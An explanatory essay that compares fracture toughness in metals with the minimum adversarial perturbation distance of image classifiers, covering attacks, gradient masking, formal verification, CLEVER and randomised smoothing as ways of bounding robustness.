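# Minimum adversarial perturbation distance as a toughness-like property of neural networks

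## What fracture toughness is and when it counts as a material constant

Fracture toughness measures how strongly a material resists the growth of an existing crack. Engineers measure it by breaking a small cracked specimen and use the result to calculate the load at which a cracked girder, pressure vessel or aircraft panel will fail. For metals, the usual measure is plane-strain fracture toughness, K_Ic, in units of megapascals times the square root of a metre (MPa√m). Window glass has a K_Ic below 1, common aluminium alloys lie roughly between 20 and 40, and some steels exceed 100.

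Neural networks have a quantity that looks similar to fracture toughness, the minimum perturbation distance. It is the size of the smallest change to an input that makes a network give the wrong answer. For an image-recognition network, that change can be too small for a person to notice. By analogy, a network could be called brittle if this distance is small and tough if it is large. K_Ic is worth tabulating because one number from one fairly inexpensive test predicts failure in shapes and under loads that nobody has tested. Whether the likeness goes deeper depends on whether the distance has similar predictive power. Engineers took decades to establish that K_Ic does, and they also found where its predictions stop working.

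### Why a crack makes stress a poor guide

The nominal stress in a bar is the load divided by the cross-sectional area. If the bar has no crack, comparing this stress with the material's strength predicts failure fairly well. A crack concentrates stress at its tip, so the natural correction is to compare the peak stress there with the strength.

Griffith (1920), in *The Phenomena of Rupture and Flow in Solids*, found that this correction does not work while studying scratches on machine parts at Britain's Royal Aircraft Establishment. Calculations showed that ordinary scratches should raise the local stress two to six times, depending on their shape but hardly at all on their size. A scratch one ten-thousandth of an inch deep should therefore weaken a one-inch shaft as much as a groove of the same shape a hundred times deeper. But most published fatigue tests put the loss of strength below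 20 per cent, and finer scratches did less harm. Griffith then checked the stress calculation by scratching a soft iron wire in a spiral and measuring how far it twisted under load. The scratches did multiply the stress by three or four, so the error had to be in the rule for failure.

Griffith replaced it with an energy balance. Take a wide plate under tension σ, with a crack of length 2a through it. In modern notation, the crack lets the plate relax and so releases elastic energy of πσ²a²/E per unit thickness, where E is the stiffness of the material (Young's modulus). Creating the two crack faces costs 4aγ, where γ is the energy of a unit of new surface. The release grows with the square of the crack length and the cost grows only in proportion to it, so beyond some length every further bit of growth pays for itself. Setting the two rates equal gives

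σ√(πa) = √(2Eγ).

The left side contains only the load and the crack, and the right side only the material. The constant in the 1920 paper has an extra factor, which Griffith later corrected, but the dependence on crack length is the same. Griffith tested the prediction by bursting cracked glass tubes and bulbs with internal pressure, and found that the breaking stress times the square root of the crack length was nearly constant.

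For metals the formula predicts strengths that are far too low. Zhu and Joyce (2012), in *Review of fracture toughness (G, K, J, CTOD, CTOA) testing and standardization*, trace the repair. Metal at the crack tip deforms permanently before it parts, and this plastic deformation absorbs far more energy than the new surfaces do. George Irwin and Egon Orowan added the plastic energy to the balance. In 1957 Irwin, at the US Naval Research Laboratory, turned from the energy of the whole plate to the stresses close to the tip, which for any crack in an elastic body that is opening under load have the form

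σ_ij = K / √(2πr) × f_ij(θ).

Here r is the distance from the tip, θ is the angle, and the functions f_ij are the same for every such crack. The load, the crack length and the shape of the part affect these stresses only through K, the stress intensity factor. For the wide plate K equals σ√(πa), which is the left side of Griffith's equation, and the energy released per unit of crack growth is K²/E in a thin plate. For other shapes,

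K = Yσ√(πa),

where Y is a dimensionless factor that engineers look up in a handbook or compute. The crack starts to grow when K reaches the critical value K_Ic.

Suppose a plate has a K_Ic of 30 MPa√m and carries a tensile stress of 150 MPa, and suppose it has a shallow crack running in from one edge, for which Y is 1.12. The critical length is

a = (1/π) × (30 / (1.12 × 150))² ≈ 0.010 m,

or about 10 mm. Plenty of aluminium alloys can carry two or three times that stress when they have no crack, so the stress alone would give no warning. At 300 MPa the critical crack shrinks to 2.5 mm, and at 75 MPa it grows to about 41 mm. Engineers also use such calculations to decide how often to inspect a structure.

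### Why a small specimen can predict a large structure

If two cracks of different shapes, in differently loaded parts, have the same K, then the leading term of the stress around their tips is the same. So is the size of the small region where the metal yields, which Irwin estimated as

r_y = (1/2π) × (K/σ_ys)²,

with σ_ys the yield strength, the stress at which permanent deformation sets in. The metal at the tip is then in nearly the same state whether the crack is in a specimen that fits in one hand or in the hull of a ship, and it should give way at the same K.

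The match is only approximate because the formula for the stress is the first term of a series. It fails far from the tip, where the edges of the part matter, and very close to it, where the metal has yielded. *Continuum and Micromechanics Treatment of Constraint in Fracture* (Dodds, Shih and Anderson, 1992) describes a ring between these regions where the formula must hold, larger than the yielded zone and the grains of the metal but much smaller than the part. While such a ring exists, the distant load affects the tip only through K. In the plate above, with a yield strength of 500 MPa, the yielded zone would be about 0.6 mm across, small enough compared with the 10 mm crack for the ring to exist.

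A load can act on a crack in three ways. In mode I, the opening mode, it pulls the two faces straight apart. In mode II, one face slides over the other in the direction of crack growth, and in mode III, the faces slide past each other sideways, as in tearing paper. Each mode has its own stress intensity factor, and the "I" in K_Ic refers to mode I. A K_Ic value does not by itself give the resistance to sliding or tearing.

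Fracture toughness also differs from toughness in the everyday engineering sense, the energy a material absorbs before it breaks. That energy can be measured as the area under the stress-strain curve of an uncracked bar, in joules per cubic metre, or as the energy a swinging hammer loses when it breaks a notched bar, as in the Charpy impact test. Materials that score high on one measure often score high on the others, but K_Ic describes a sharp crack at the moment it starts to grow, and only K_Ic goes into the formula for K. An impact energy in joules doesn't give a critical crack length without a further correlation.

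### What the test has to guarantee

The usual test for K_Ic is E399, set out in *Standard Test Method for Linear-Elastic Plane-Strain Fracture Toughness KIc of Metallic Materials* (2012) by ASTM, the American standards organisation. A technician grows a sharp crack from a machined notch by repeatedly loading the specimen, then pulls or bends it with slowly increasing force and records how far the mouth of the crack opens. The plot of force against opening starts as a straight line. The technician calculates a provisional toughness, K_Q, from the force at which the slope has effectively dropped by 5 per cent, which corresponds to crack growth of about 2 per cent.

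K_Q counts as K_Ic only if the specimen turns out to have been large enough. The ligament, meaning the uncracked width ahead of the crack, must be at least

2.5 × (K_Ic/σ_ys)²,

which is about sixteen times Irwin's estimate of the yielded zone. The specimen must also break at no more than 1.10 times the force used for K_Q. Since the size rule contains the very quantity under test, ASTM warns that nobody can be sure beforehand of getting a valid result. For the plate in the worked example the minimum ligament is 9 mm. A soft, tough steel with a K_Ic of 200 and a yield strength of 350 MPa would need 0.8 m, hence a specimen some 1.6 m wide, and for many such steels no valid K_Ic exists in practice.

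The phrase "plane strain" reflects an older observation that measured toughness depends on thickness. In the middle of a thick plate, the surrounding metal stops the material at the crack tip from contracting sideways, so tension builds up in all three directions and yielding becomes harder. In a thin sheet the metal is free to contract, more of it yields, and the crack needs more energy to grow. Irwin's measurements on the aluminium alloy 7075-T6, which Zhu and Joyce reproduce, show the critical energy falling as the plate gets thicker and then levelling off at a minimum. The ASTM committee began with thin sections but came to suspect that the thickness-dependent value was not a single-valued property. It then turned to thick specimens, where the minimum seemed more fundamental. The committee thus obtained its constant partly by choosing conditions under which the measured value seemed to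 stop changing.

ASTM states that K_Ic can be expected to vary even within the permitted range of specimen proportions, and may rise with ligament size, but that it still represents a lower limit. Wallin (2005), in *Critical Assessment of the Standard ASTM E 399*, re-examined the data behind the standard and was more critical. The alloys in those early programmes failed by ductile tearing, so their resistance to crack growth increased as the crack advanced. Their measured toughness generally rose with specimen size, although theory predicted that it would fall. Much of the evidence suggested that the ligament was the controlling dimension, whereas the standard's developers had assumed it was the thickness.

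K_Ic depends on specimen size partly because engineers read it at 2 per cent crack growth, which is 1 mm in a specimen 50 mm wide and 4 mm in one 200 mm wide. The reading for the larger specimen therefore falls further up a rising curve. ASTM's *Standard Test Method for Linear-Elastic Plane-Strain Fracture Toughness of Metallic Materials* (2023) includes an optional second value, K_Isi, which engineers read at a fixed 0.5 mm of growth and which depends less on size. Wallin's criticism weakens the claim that K_Ic is a size-independent floor, but it does much less to undermine K as a description of the crack tip. Engineers still use both.

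### Temperature, scatter and constraint

A K_Ic value holds for one temperature, one loading rate and one environment. Repeated loading or corrosion can make a crack grow when K is below K_Ic, and some metals are less tough when loaded quickly. Temperature matters most for ferritic steels, the ordinary structural steels of ships, bridges and reactor vessels. These steels tear slowly when warm, but as they cool through a range of temperatures, they start to fail by cleavage, a sudden splitting through the grains, and their toughness drops steeply.

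In that range two specimens from the same plate can also give very different results. Dodds and colleagues describe the common explanation, the weakest-link model: cleavage starts at some small hard particle near the crack tip, and the result of a test depends on how large that particle is and where it happens to sit. A longer crack front takes in more particles and so is more likely to include a bad one. E399 excludes such steels. A separate ASTM standard, E1921, treats their toughness as a distribution,

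P = 1 − exp{−[(K − K_min)/(K_0 − K_min)]⁴},

where P is the probability that a specimen has failed by the time its stress intensity reaches K. The lower limit K_min and the exponent 4 are fixed for the whole class of steels. Only K_0, the level at which 63.2 per cent of specimens have failed, has to come from tests, and according to Zhu and Joyce six valid repeats are the minimum. The scatter stays as large as before, but an engineer can now calculate with it.

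Constraint, the degree to which the surrounding metal prevents the material at the crack tip from yielding, is harder to deal with. Chao and Lam (2009), in *Constraint Effect in Fracture*, observe that "constraint effect" once meant contained plasticity and now covers any dependence of measured toughness on the geometry of the specimen or structure. The standard specimen has a deep crack and is usually loaded in bending, which gives high constraint. Cracks in service are often shallow and loaded in tension, and a nearby free surface lets the metal yield more easily, which raises the apparent toughness. The laboratory value therefore tends to be conservative, but Zhu and Joyce point out that the test standards don't define the margin.

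Engineers cannot always use larger specimens either. Nevalainen (1997), in *The effect of specimen and flaw dimensions on fracture toughness*, gives the example of reactor steel. To learn how radiation embrittles it, engineers must irradiate specimens in a chamber that is too small for the specimen sizes the standards require.

Around 1991 Noel O'Dowd and Fong Shih proposed describing the crack tip with two numbers. The first, J, measures the energy that drives the crack and remains usable when a good deal of metal has yielded; when the yielded zone is small, J and K carry the same information. The second, Q, measures constraint:

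Q = (σ_actual − σ_reference) / σ_0, at a distance 2J/σ_0 ahead of the tip.

Both stresses in the numerator pull the crack open, σ_0 is the yield strength, and the reference is the stress for a highly constrained crack at the same J. Q is near zero for a deeply cracked bend specimen and negative for shallow or tension-loaded cracks. Fracture toughness is then a curve, J_c(Q), instead of a single value, and engineers map it by breaking specimens with cracks of different depths. To assess a structure, they calculate how its J and Q change as the load rises and find where that path meets the curve.

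Dodds and colleagues applied a correction of this kind to another group's tests on a mild steel at −50 °C. The raw toughness rose sharply as the cracks got shallower. When they converted each result to the value that a very large specimen would have given at the same risk of cleavage, the trend with crack depth almost disappeared, leaving some ordinary scatter. In their illustration, the conversion halves the toughness, from a J of 200 kPa·m in the tested specimen to 100 kPa·m in a very large one.

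Mapping the full curve takes many specimens at every temperature of interest, so Dodds and colleagues used a model of cleavage that needs only a few. The two-number account also failed to explain at least one set of results. The reported toughness for surface cracks under tension in two directions at once was 25 to 40 per cent lower than in standard specimens with cracks of similar relative depth, but Dodds and colleagues calculated that tension in the second direction had only a minor effect. In Nevalainen's experiments, the correction based on equal risk of cleavage also did better than Q.

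### Four conditions for a material constant

K_Ic is therefore a material constant only under many conditions, which let us state the criteria any quantity must meet to count as one.

1. The value must not depend on the measuring method. Different laboratories, and different accepted specimens, should agree to within a known error.
2. Each material must have one value or a known spread. "Material" here includes its condition, since heat treatment, rolling direction and temperature all change K_Ic.
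3. The value must come with a stated range of validity. For K_Ic the size rule and the limit on breaking force mark the edge of that range, and a test that fails them gives no K_Ic.
4. A formula must carry the value to other shapes and loads. K = Yσ√(πa) does this for K_Ic, and calculations of J and Q extend it to cases where constraint differs.

The best evidence for method independence is a pair of trials that ASTM summarises. In each trial, nine laboratories tested the same four alloys. One trial used 180 bend specimens, and the other used 216 compact specimens, which the machine pulls apart by two pins. The last column below applies the size rule to the bend results.

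| Alloy | Yield strength (MPa) | K_Ic, bend (MPa√m) | K_Ic, compact (MPa√m) | Minimum ligament (mm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aluminium 2219-T851 | 353 | 35.9 | 35.6 | 26 |
| Maraging steel, 18% nickel | 1903 | 57.0 | 59.1 | 2.2 |
| Steel 4340, tempered at 500 °F | 1641 | 48.6 | 50.4 | 2.2 |
| Steel 4340, tempered at 800 °F | 1420 | 87.8 | 87.8 | 9.6 |

Toughness values from the two specimen shapes agree within 4 per cent for every alloy, and the standard deviation across laboratories is between about 4 and 7 per cent. The organisers chose uniform alloys well away from any brittle transition, so this agreement is close to the best case. The two rows for steel 4340 show that the same steel is 80 per cent tougher after tempering at the higher temperature, so a material's name has to include its condition.

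ASTM adds that no material has an accepted true value of K_Ic against which to check a test for bias. A quantity from another field should only have to perform about as well as K_Ic, and its failures should be about as well documented.

### Classifiers, attacks and norms

The networks are mostly classifiers, programs that assign each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "cat", "dog" and "truck". The input is a list of numbers. For a photograph, these are the brightness values of each pixel in each colour, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. The network passes them through layers of weighted sums and simple nonlinear functions, using weights learned in training, and produces one score for each class. Its answer is the class with the highest score. If the scores are 4.1 for cat, 3.6 for dog and −2.0 for truck, the answer is cat. The margin is the gap between the top two scores, here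 0.5. Because it is a difference between outputs, it does not directly give the distance the input would have to move to change the answer.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed, usually slightly, so that the model gets it wrong. Random noise of the same size seldom has this effect, so the attacker searches for a direction in which the model's scores change quickly. The threat model is the set of changes that an analyst assumes an attacker can make. One threat model allows every pixel to change by up to 8/255 of the brightness scale, and another allows any change inside a small patch, like a sticker on the object. A robustness figure means little without its threat model, much as a K_Ic value means little without the loading mode and test conditions.

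Most threat models limit the size of a change, measured by a norm, which is a rule that turns a list of differences into a single number. Suppose an attacker changes the input (0.2, 0.5, 0.9) to (0.2, 0.8, 0.5). The differences are (0, 0.3, −0.4), and the four usual norms measure them as follows.

- The l0 norm counts the entries that changed, which gives 2. (Strictly it is not a norm, because doubling a change does not double its size.)
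- The l1 norm adds up the absolute differences: 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7.
- The l2 norm is the ordinary Euclidean length: √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5.
- The l-infinity norm takes the largest single difference, 0.4.

This attack falls within a threat model that allows changes of up to 0.6 in the l2 norm but outside one that allows changes of up to 0.35 in the l-infinity norm.

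## The minimum perturbation distance: definition and measurement

Once an analyst has chosen a norm, the smallest change that alters a network's answer has a definite size. Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, write this distance as

ρ(x) = inf{‖e‖ : F(x + e) ≠ F(x)}.

Here F(x) is the class that the network assigns to the input x, e is the change, and ‖e‖ is its size. The infimum, inf, is the largest number that is no greater than the size of any change that alters the class. The network divides the space of all inputs into regions, one or more for each class, and ρ(x) is the distance from x to the nearest border, which is called the decision boundary. The formula uses an infimum instead of a minimum because the scores of two classes tie exactly on the border between them, so a change may have to go slightly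 past it to alter the class.

This definition compares the network's prediction on the perturbed input with its prediction on the original input. It doesn't use the correct label, so it also works for unlabelled inputs, and a cat picture that the network classifies as a dog still has a positive distance. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) measures from the correct label instead, so a misclassified input has distance zero. The two definitions give the same distance for any input that the network classifies correctly.

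Etmann and colleagues describe a network by the mean of ρ(x) over the data distribution. In their experiments they report medians instead, because a weak attack sometimes produces a very large distance that distorts the mean.

The robustness-perturbation curve keeps more of the information. It plots robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the network classifies correctly under every change up to size ε, against ε. Take five test images, one of them misclassified (distance 0) and the others at distances 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8. The curve starts at 80 per cent, drops to 60 at 0.1, to 40 at 0.2 and to 20 at 0.4, and reaches zero at 0.8. The area under it is

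0.8 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.30,

which is also the mean of the five distances. The two always agree if misclassified inputs count as zero.

Robust accuracy at one size is a single point on this curve, and the choice of size can change which of two networks ranks higher. Suppose a second network also gets one image wrong and has a distance of 0.25 for each of the other four. At ε = 0.15 its robust accuracy is 80 per cent, against 60 per cent for the first network, but at ε = 0.3 it is zero, against 40 per cent. In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Berger and colleagues (2025) similarly object that somebody has to choose the size beforehand, perhaps without knowing what size matters, and that the result doesn't show how much change each input tolerates.

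The distance does not measure how many directions lead to a wrong answer. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020) explains that random noise seldom changes an answer because the decision boundary is far away in most directions. Two inputs may have the same ρ(x) even if only a narrow range of directions leads to a wrong answer for one and many directions do for the other. In 2023, Raphael Olivier and Bhiksha Raj proposed a separate measure for this called adversarial sparsity, which describes how hard it is to find a successful change of limited size when the search may only use some of the directions.

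### From margin to distance

The margin is easy to compute from a network's scores, but it depends on their scale. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, note that multiplying every score by the same positive number leaves all of a network's decisions unchanged. Multiplying by ten therefore makes every margin ten times larger but does not change ρ(x) for any input. Converting a margin into a distance also requires knowing how fast the margin shrinks as the input moves.

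Write m(x) for the margin of the class that the network chose at x. As the input moves, the answer changes when m falls to zero. For a small change e,

m(x + e) ≈ m(x) + ∇m(x)·e,

where the gradient ∇m(x) lists how fast the margin changes with each number in the input. Among all changes of the same Euclidean length, the one that points straight against the gradient lowers the margin most, by ‖∇m(x)‖ × ‖e‖. Setting the result to zero gives the l2 estimate

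ρ(x) ≈ m(x) / ‖∇m(x)‖.

With more than two classes, the class with the second-highest score may not have the nearest decision boundary. If a class trails the top score by 3 and the gap closes at a rate of 10 per unit of distance, its boundary is 0.3 away. That is closer than the boundary of a class that trails by 2 with a gap that closes at a rate of 4, which is 0.5 away. To find the minimum distance, one therefore divides the gap by the rate for every other class and takes the smallest result. For other norms, the formula is the same except that the gradient is measured in the dual norm.

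The estimate is exact if the scores are linear (strictly, affine) all the way from x to the boundary. Many networks are built from ReLU units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero, so their scores are linear within each of many regions of the input space. But Etmann and colleagues observe that the boundary usually lies outside the region that contains x. They trained versions of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, to different levels of robustness on the ImageNet photographs, and found that the estimate was still fairly close to the distances found by three attacks.

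A guarantee needs a limit on the gradient everywhere the input might go. The Lipschitz constant L of the margin is the smallest number for which

|m(x) − m(x′)| ≤ L‖x − x′‖

holds for every pair of inputs in a region. A change of size ‖e‖ can then lower the margin by at most L‖e‖, so the answer cannot change while ‖e‖ is smaller than m(x)/L. Hence

ρ(x) ≥ m(x) / L.

In this bound, L is the largest gradient norm in the region. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) proves the bound for any lp norm with p of at least 1, including for ReLU networks, whose gradient jumps where the linear pieces meet.

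Suppose an input has a margin of 2 and a gradient norm of 4, and L is 5. The estimate is 2/4 = 0.5 and the lower bound is 2/5 = 0.4. The true distance is at least 0.4, but it can be above or below 0.5. It might be 0.42 if the margin drops more steeply on the way to the boundary, or 0.8 if the slope levels off. Multiplying all the scores by ten changes the margin, gradient norm and L to 20, 40 and 50, but leaves both results the same.

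### Breaking load and toughness

These formulas allow a closer comparison with fracture. What follows is an inference from the definitions and not a published result.

The distance ρ(x) describes a network at one input, much as a breaking load describes one specimen. Two plates of the same alloy break at different loads if one has a 10 mm crack and the other a 2.5 mm crack, so neither load is the toughness of the alloy. Similarly, a single network has a small distance at an input that is ambiguous for it and a larger distance at a clear input. The average distance over a test set therefore depends on which inputs are in the set, much as the average breaking load of a batch of plates depends on their cracks.

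In the bound ρ(x) ≥ m(x) × (1/L), the margin m(x) depends on the input, while 1/L is a property of the network. The factor 1/L is the guaranteed distance per unit of margin. It corresponds to K_Ic in the fracture formula, so it is a closer candidate for toughness than ρ(x).

1/L is still a weak candidate for a counterpart to toughness. Multiplying the scores by ten divides 1/L by ten without changing any decision, so comparing two networks would require a convention, such as scaling the scores until the average margin on some reference data is 1. The measure would then depend on the data again. Also, a crack is predicted to grow when K reaches K_Ic, whereas a change of size m(x)/L is only the point beyond which the decision is no longer guaranteed to stay the same. The bound would predict failures only if the true distances exceeded it by a known factor, as Y is known for each shape of cracked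 part.

A worst-case L usually makes the floor far too low. It comes from the steepest place in the whole input space, which may be far from any photograph. Nobody can search that whole space, so in practice people bound how much each layer can stretch its input and multiply the bounds. If each of ten layers can at most double a difference, the product is 1,024. For the input above, with its margin of 2 and gradient norm of 4, the floor would then be about 0.002, while the estimate would be 0.5. The product is accurate only if each layer's output points in exactly the direction that the next layer stretches most, which rarely happens. Szegedy and colleagues computed global constants this way in 2013, and Weng and colleagues report that such constants often give very loose bounds.

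A local Lipschitz constant L, taken over a ball of radius R around x, gives a better lower bound on the minimum perturbation distance than a global constant does. The bound is the smaller of m(x)/L and R, where m(x) is the margin at x. But this L applies only to a single input, and a constant that holds for the whole network is too loose to predict much.

### Attacks give upper bounds

If someone finds a change of size 0.7 that alters the network's answer, ρ(x) is at most 0.7. Finding the smallest such change is NP-hard, so every known exact method can take impractically long as the network grows. Attacks therefore use rules of thumb to search for it, and Croce and Hein found that attacks sometimes drastically overestimate ρ(x).

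DeepFool, which Seyed-Mohsen Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues published in 2016, repeatedly moves the input to where the boundary would be if the network were linear, recomputing the gradients at each step, until the network's answer changes. It is fast, but it has no step that moves the search back towards the original input, so it tends to go further than necessary. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner's 2017 attack minimises the squared size of the change to the input plus c times a penalty for leaving the answer unchanged, and repeats this for different values of c. It finds smaller changes than DeepFool but needs much more computation.

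Croce and Hein designed their attack, FAB, to be quick and still stay close to the start. At each step FAB does the following.

1. It approximates the network as linear at the current point and picks the rival class whose approximate border is nearest.
2. It computes the closest point on that border to the current point and the closest point to the original input, then moves to a weighted average of the two, overshooting slightly.
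3. If the answer has changed, it records the distance, retreats a tenth of the way towards the original input and continues from there.

FAB finally refines the best point along the straight line back to the original input, and it can restart from random nearby points. Because it searches for the smallest change to each input, a single run gives the whole curve of robustness against perturbation size, whereas an attack that searches for any successful change within a fixed size must be rerun for each size.

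The most widely used fixed-size attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeatedly moves the input in the direction that most increases the network's training loss, while keeping the perturbation within the allowed size. Multiplying the network's output scores by a very large number makes the gradient of that loss vanish at any correctly classified input, so PGD stalls and the network seems robust, although its decision boundary has not moved. This is an example of gradient masking, in which the gradients become useless to the attacker but the network remains vulnerable. FAB gives the same output however the scores are scaled, but there are other kinds of gradient masking.

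How far off are attacks in practice? Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, ran 102 implementations of 20 attacks against image classifiers, with the same limit on how often each could query the network. For every image they kept the smallest distance that any attack found, which gave them a pooled curve. Their optimality index scores each attack against it:

ξ = (A₀ε₀ − S_attack) / (A₀ε₀ − S_pooled).

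A₀ is the accuracy on unchanged images, ε₀ is the perturbation size at which the pooled curve reaches zero, and S is the area under a curve up to ε₀. An attack that matches the pooled result on every image scores 1, and one that never succeeds within ε₀ scores 0.

The index is lenient as a measure of distance accuracy, because an attack can get a high score while substantially overstating distances. Suppose A₀ = 0.9 and ε₀ = 1, and the areas under the curve are 0.45 for the attack and 0.30 for the pool. The index is then (0.9 − 0.45)/(0.9 − 0.30) = 0.75. But the area under the curve is a mean distance, so the attack has overstated the mean distance by at least half.

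Only a few attacks outperformed the rest. Cinà and colleagues also found five programming errors, and different implementations of the same attack gave significantly different results. Many implementations return the last changed input they tried, even if an earlier one was closer. The pooled distance is the best available estimate, but it is still an upper bound, so an index of 1 means only that no other tested attack did better.

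### Exact search and its limits

A lower bound requires proof that no change within some radius alters the answer. Tjeng and colleagues obtain one by writing the entire network as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables can take any value and others only whole numbers. Take a ReLU unit with input z, which lies between a negative limit l and a positive limit u, and output y. The constraints

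y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ ua, y ≤ z − l(1 − a), a = 0 or 1

reproduce it exactly. If a is 1 they force y = z, and if a is 0 they force y = 0. A solver then minimises the size of the change, subject to these constraints and to the answer being wrong. If it runs to completion, the result is ρ(x) itself.

Each unit whose input can take either sign adds a yes-or-no choice, and n such units allow up to 2ⁿ combinations. Tjeng and colleagues reduced the number of combinations by showing that the inputs to most units keep one sign throughout the region being searched. This helped make their method two to three orders of magnitude faster than the best earlier one. They tested a classifier for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, allowing changes of up to 0.1 in the l-infinity norm. They found adversarial examples for 4.38 per cent of the test images and proved that none existed for the others, which gave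 the exact robust accuracy for this network and perturbation size.

A verifier that gives only a yes-or-no result at a given perturbation size can still be used to find the distance, by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it. Bosman and colleagues used a parallel version of this search on networks for MNIST digits, the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs. The search worked well on the MNIST networks, but verification required too much computation to give reliable distances for some of the CIFAR-10 and traffic-sign networks.

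The annual verification competition shows how much the tools have improved since then. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report results for six convolutional networks that Kaulen had trained specifically for provable robustness. The results come from α,β-CROWN, the competition's winner, which had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images per network. TinyImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet. The last column adds the undecided images to the proved ones to show where robust accuracy could lie.

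| Data and l-infinity size | Network | Accuracy, unchanged images (%) | Proved robust (%) | Undecided (%) | Possible robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.5 | 66.0 | 6.6 | 66.0–72.6 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.4 | 60.3 | 14.3 | 60.3–74.6 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.2 | 35.5 | 1.3 | 35.5–36.8 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.7 | 34.6 | 1.3 | 34.6–35.9 |
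| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.2 | 27.8 | 2.4 | 27.8–30.2 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.9 | 28.4 | 4.0 | 28.4–32.4 |

The range is narrow for most of these networks, but the ranges for the standard and wide networks overlap in every pair, so the best available verifier cannot establish which is more robust. At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, the share of images proved robust is almost six points higher for the standard network, yet the wide network could still be more robust.

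Kaulen drew 60 questions from these six networks for the competition, deliberately including many questions that are slow to solve. The best tool settled 38 of them. Most of the competition's networks are small by current standards. The two residual networks for CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR with 100 classes, have 2.5 and 3.8 million parameters. The α,β-CROWN team contributed two vision transformers, which are related in architecture to today's large models but have only two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters. One benchmark uses a network with 138 million parameters, but it has just 18 questions, and some allow changes to only a single pixel.

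Even an exact answer is slightly uncertain, because the proofs usually assume exact arithmetic while computers round. An input very close to the boundary can therefore switch sides when the software changes. Ladner and colleagues fixed the software version for checking counterexamples and didn't penalise tools for output errors of up to 0.0001. They acknowledge that this makes borderline cases reproducible but still dependent on the implementation. With a gradient norm of 4, a score error of 0.0001 moves the boundary by only about 0.000025. Mistakes in the verifiers are potentially more serious. The organisers recorded 94 results from the fourth-placed tool that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and one such result from the winner.

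### CLEVER, an estimated lower bound

Exact search is slow and Lipschitz products are loose, so Weng and colleagues tried to estimate the local Lipschitz constant by sampling. Their score, CLEVER (Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness), uses random points drawn in batches from a ball around the input. One calculates the gradient norm of the margin at each point and records the largest value in each batch, then fits an extreme value distribution to these maxima to estimate the largest gradient norm anywhere in the ball. The score is the margin divided by this estimate, capped at the radius of the ball.

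Weng and colleagues presented CLEVER as the first attack-independent robustness measure that works for any neural network classifier. If that claim had held up, CLEVER would have largely met the first condition for a material constant. Its scores agreed well with the distances that strong attacks found on large ImageNet networks.

Ian Goodfellow replied in 2018 that an estimate of a lower bound is not necessarily a lower bound, and that gradient masking makes CLEVER unreliable, as it does attacks. For example, if a network first rounds every pixel to one of 16 brightness levels, its output scores are flat almost everywhere, with sudden jumps. Nearly every random sample lands on a flat part and gives a gradient of zero, so the estimated L is zero and the CLEVER score rises to its upper limit. Yet a tiny change that pushes some pixels over a rounding threshold may alter the answer. This does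 not contradict the theorem behind CLEVER, which requires a finite Lipschitz constant that this network lacks, but the sampling does not reveal that the theorem doesn't apply.

CLEVER's developers later suggested replacing the rounding step with a smooth function when computing gradients. This works if the evaluator knows where the gradients are masked, something a good attacker also needs to know. CLEVER doesn't depend on any particular attack, but it needs informative gradients, as most attacks do.

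### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gives lower bounds for large networks by replacing the base classifier f, which can be any classifier, with a new classifier g. The new classifier runs f on many copies of the input, each with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ added to every coordinate, and returns the most common answer.

Let p_A be the probability that f returns class A on the noisy input, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, state the standard bound on how fast such probabilities can change. If someone moves the input by an l2 distance r, the probability of A is still at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ), and that of B is at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + r/σ). Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. Class A stays ahead as long as

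Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ > Φ⁻¹(p_B) + r/σ,

and solving for r gives the certified radius

R = σ/2 · [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)].

With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.8 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × (0.842 + 1.282) ≈ 0.53. If f has two classes and a flat boundary at distance d, then p_A is Φ(d/σ) and R equals d, so the bound is tight.

The proof does not depend on how f works, which is why the method scales. But R is a lower bound on the distance for g, not for f. The base classifier f may have an adversarial example very close to x, in a region so small that the noise almost never lands in it. Smoothing is like heat-treating a metal, and the certificate describes only the treated metal. The noise level σ is a design choice, and raising it can extend the radius but also obscures the image and makes g less accurate.

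The measured radius also depends on the number of noisy copies sampled. Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a large network, so the certificate uses a cautious estimate from the sample. Suppose σ is 0.5 and the classifier gives the same answer for all 1,950 copies. At 99.9 per cent confidence, p_A is then at least 0.9965, and the certified radius is 1.35. If the answer were the same for all of 100,000 copies, the radius would be 1.91 for the same classifier and image.

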